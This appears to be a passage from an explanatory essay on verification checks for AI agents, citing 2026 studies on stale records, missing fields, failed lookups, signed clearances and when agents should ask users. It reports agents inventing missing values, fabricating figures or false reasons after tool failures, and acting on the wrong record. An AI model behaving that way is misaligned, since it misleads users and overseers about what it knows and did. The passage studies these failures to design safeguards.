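Even an accurate timestamp may not show whether a fact is still true. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, found that timestamp rules usually put the current fact first, except for the facts that change most often, which are the ones a company most needs to check.

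The gate also has to read the metadata late enough to catch recent revisions. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a small pipeline in which a source issued a new revision after the planning stage but before the final step. Checks on values let through work based on the old revision in all eight cases, because the value had not changed. A list of changed sources drawn up during planning also failed in all eight. Checks that reread the revision history at the final step let none through.

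### Working out what is missing

A gate can use an operation's requirements to find missing information, so it doesn't need a completeness flag. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a payroll tool that needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. If a manager writes only "give Sarah a bonus", the software can identify what is missing from the tool's list of required fields, and the agent can ask for it.

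Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this field check with seven models in 144 simulated personnel and computing scenarios, alongside a check on the state of the system and a separate language model that judged whether the user had approved the action. In the 120 scenarios where the agent should have paused, it did so 51% to 80% of the time without the checks, depending on the model, and 88% to 91% with them. In the 24 where it should have gone ahead, it did so 75% to 92% of the time with the checks. Instructions to be careful were less dependable, cutting GPT-4o's rate of going ahead when it should from 79% to 4%. The results cover all three checks together, and only 36 scenarios involved a missing field, so they are limited evidence for the field check alone.

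An agent can also get past this check by guessing a value for the required field. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them. The gate therefore needs to trace each value to the user's message or a record, as Yang and Wang's program did with the numbers in design briefs.

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a stricter system that answered sales staff's questions for about two years. It held a few thousand question templates with blanks for items such as the product and the city. The system asked for whatever was missing, restated the question for the user to confirm, and declined any question that fit no template. Wu reports no accuracy figures and acknowledges that a badly written template would produce wrong answers without warning and that users might confirm a question carelessly.

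A schema, the formal list of what an operation needs, can reveal only the gaps its author foresaw. The schema for the deletion tool in the opening example might require a group of customers and a cutoff date, and the worker's request contained both. It would have saved the forty accounts only if it had also required a search of the lawyers' list. A schema is still better than the completeness flag, because the company has to think of the list once instead of relying on every worker to remember it. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that writing such rules for hundreds of tools would be a heavy burden and require people who know each field.

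### Failed lookups and true zeros

A gate that checks a record must also account for why a value is missing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes giving every required lookup one of four statuses: resolved, empty match (the search worked but found nothing), lookup error, or stale. If any required fact is unresolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or refer the case to a person.

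In Song's example, a company needs 600 kilowatts from two data centres. One has 400 available, and the other's record is missing. Software that treats the missing record as zero reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. Song's version reports insufficient evidence and names the data centre with no record. If the record exists and shows zero, both versions correctly report the shortage. Song tested only three such cases, none involving a language model. The figures in a second case study are invented, so the wider method is still a proposal.

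There is better evidence that an explicit failure status helps. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, then made the tool return unusable results. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering. When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest. When it reported "ok" but redacted the value, 45.3% were. Across all types of failure, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the model had to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. That statement is also a declaration, but it concerns a result the model has just received, so ignorance is much less of a problem than with a completeness flag.

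The software can report a failure only if it can detect one. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested data services that returned no rows when a search used a term they did not recognise. Models looking for "information security" also tried "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only the term "it". After such silent failures, agents wrongly reported that nothing existed in 41% of cases and invented a figure in 12%. In Song's scheme, this search would count as an empty match, and somebody who knows the source would have to decide in advance whether that proves nothing is there.

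### Signatures from separate bodies

Some of the facts a gate needs are in other organisations' records. For these, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a system in which an agent collects signed statements but cannot write them. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the agent would go through these steps:

1. It tells a central hub what it wants to do. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of facts that need confirmation.
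2. It takes the identifier to the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and a licence registry. Each checks its own fact and signs the result, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the signed facts.
4. If the facts satisfy the rule, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

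The agent cannot forge a clearance or reuse one from another patient's prescription. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but has not measured whether the design prevents wrong actions. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but the statement may still be false. If the interaction service uses an outdated list, it can sign a wrong clearance. Facts can also change between the signature and the action, a risk that the expiry time reduces but does not remove.

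### When to ask and when to look

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that an agent should look up a fact if it can do so without changing anything, and ask the user if no lookup can settle it. They tested agents on 16 tasks, such as cancelling the flight reservation for "Sophia Silva" when two reservations match. Acting without asking was wrong in every row of the table except the first.

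| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record when the search counted it, but they had no reason to look for it when nothing indicated that it existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every available lookup gives the same results whether there is one match or two, an agent will act without first asking just as often in either case. A search tool that lists or counts every match fixes this.

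The user's claims had mixed effects on the earlier agents. In tasks such as deleting a folder that the user called empty when the record showed one item, agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. But in the reservation tasks, adding "there is only one" raised the rate from 65% to 78%, even though the search had counted two. The claim seems to have prompted agents to check the record in the first case and reassured them in the second.

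An agent may be able to find most of what it needs without asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps in simulated retail and airline service where something was uncertain. In 89.1% of them, the answer was in records, tools, company rules or a calculation. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it. The simulated companies had well-kept databases, so agents in real workplaces may need to ask more often.

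To choose between the two, Li and colleagues' software generates five possible readings of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each next action under every reading. If *H* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, then:

uncertainty about the user's goal = *H*(average of the readings) − average *H* within each reading

uncertainty about the facts = average *H* within each reading

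Suppose a traveller asks for "a later flight", which could mean later that day or on a later date. If each reading points to one definite booking, the agent is uncertain only about the goal, so it should ask. If both readings leave the same two flights equally likely because the agent hasn't checked for seats, it is uncertain only about the facts, so it should look them up. The software asks first when uncertainty about the goal is high, because the answer may determine what to look up.

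Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 28.2% of tasks with this method and 17.4% without it. It completed 25.2% with only the extra questions and 22.9% with only the extra lookups. Asking therefore helped more than its 10.9% share suggests, perhaps because an agent that misunderstands the goal looks up the wrong things.

No record contains a preference that the user has never expressed. Yang and Wang's fixed rules passed misread design briefs for this reason, and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub would approve a properly documented prescription that the doctor had not meant to request. In such cases the gate has to ask the user, and it can check the answer only against something on file. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.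 A search tool that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched kept the completion rate close to its level with only one such customer, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully. Nothing on file can confirm a traveller's choice between two flights, so the gate has to accept the answer.
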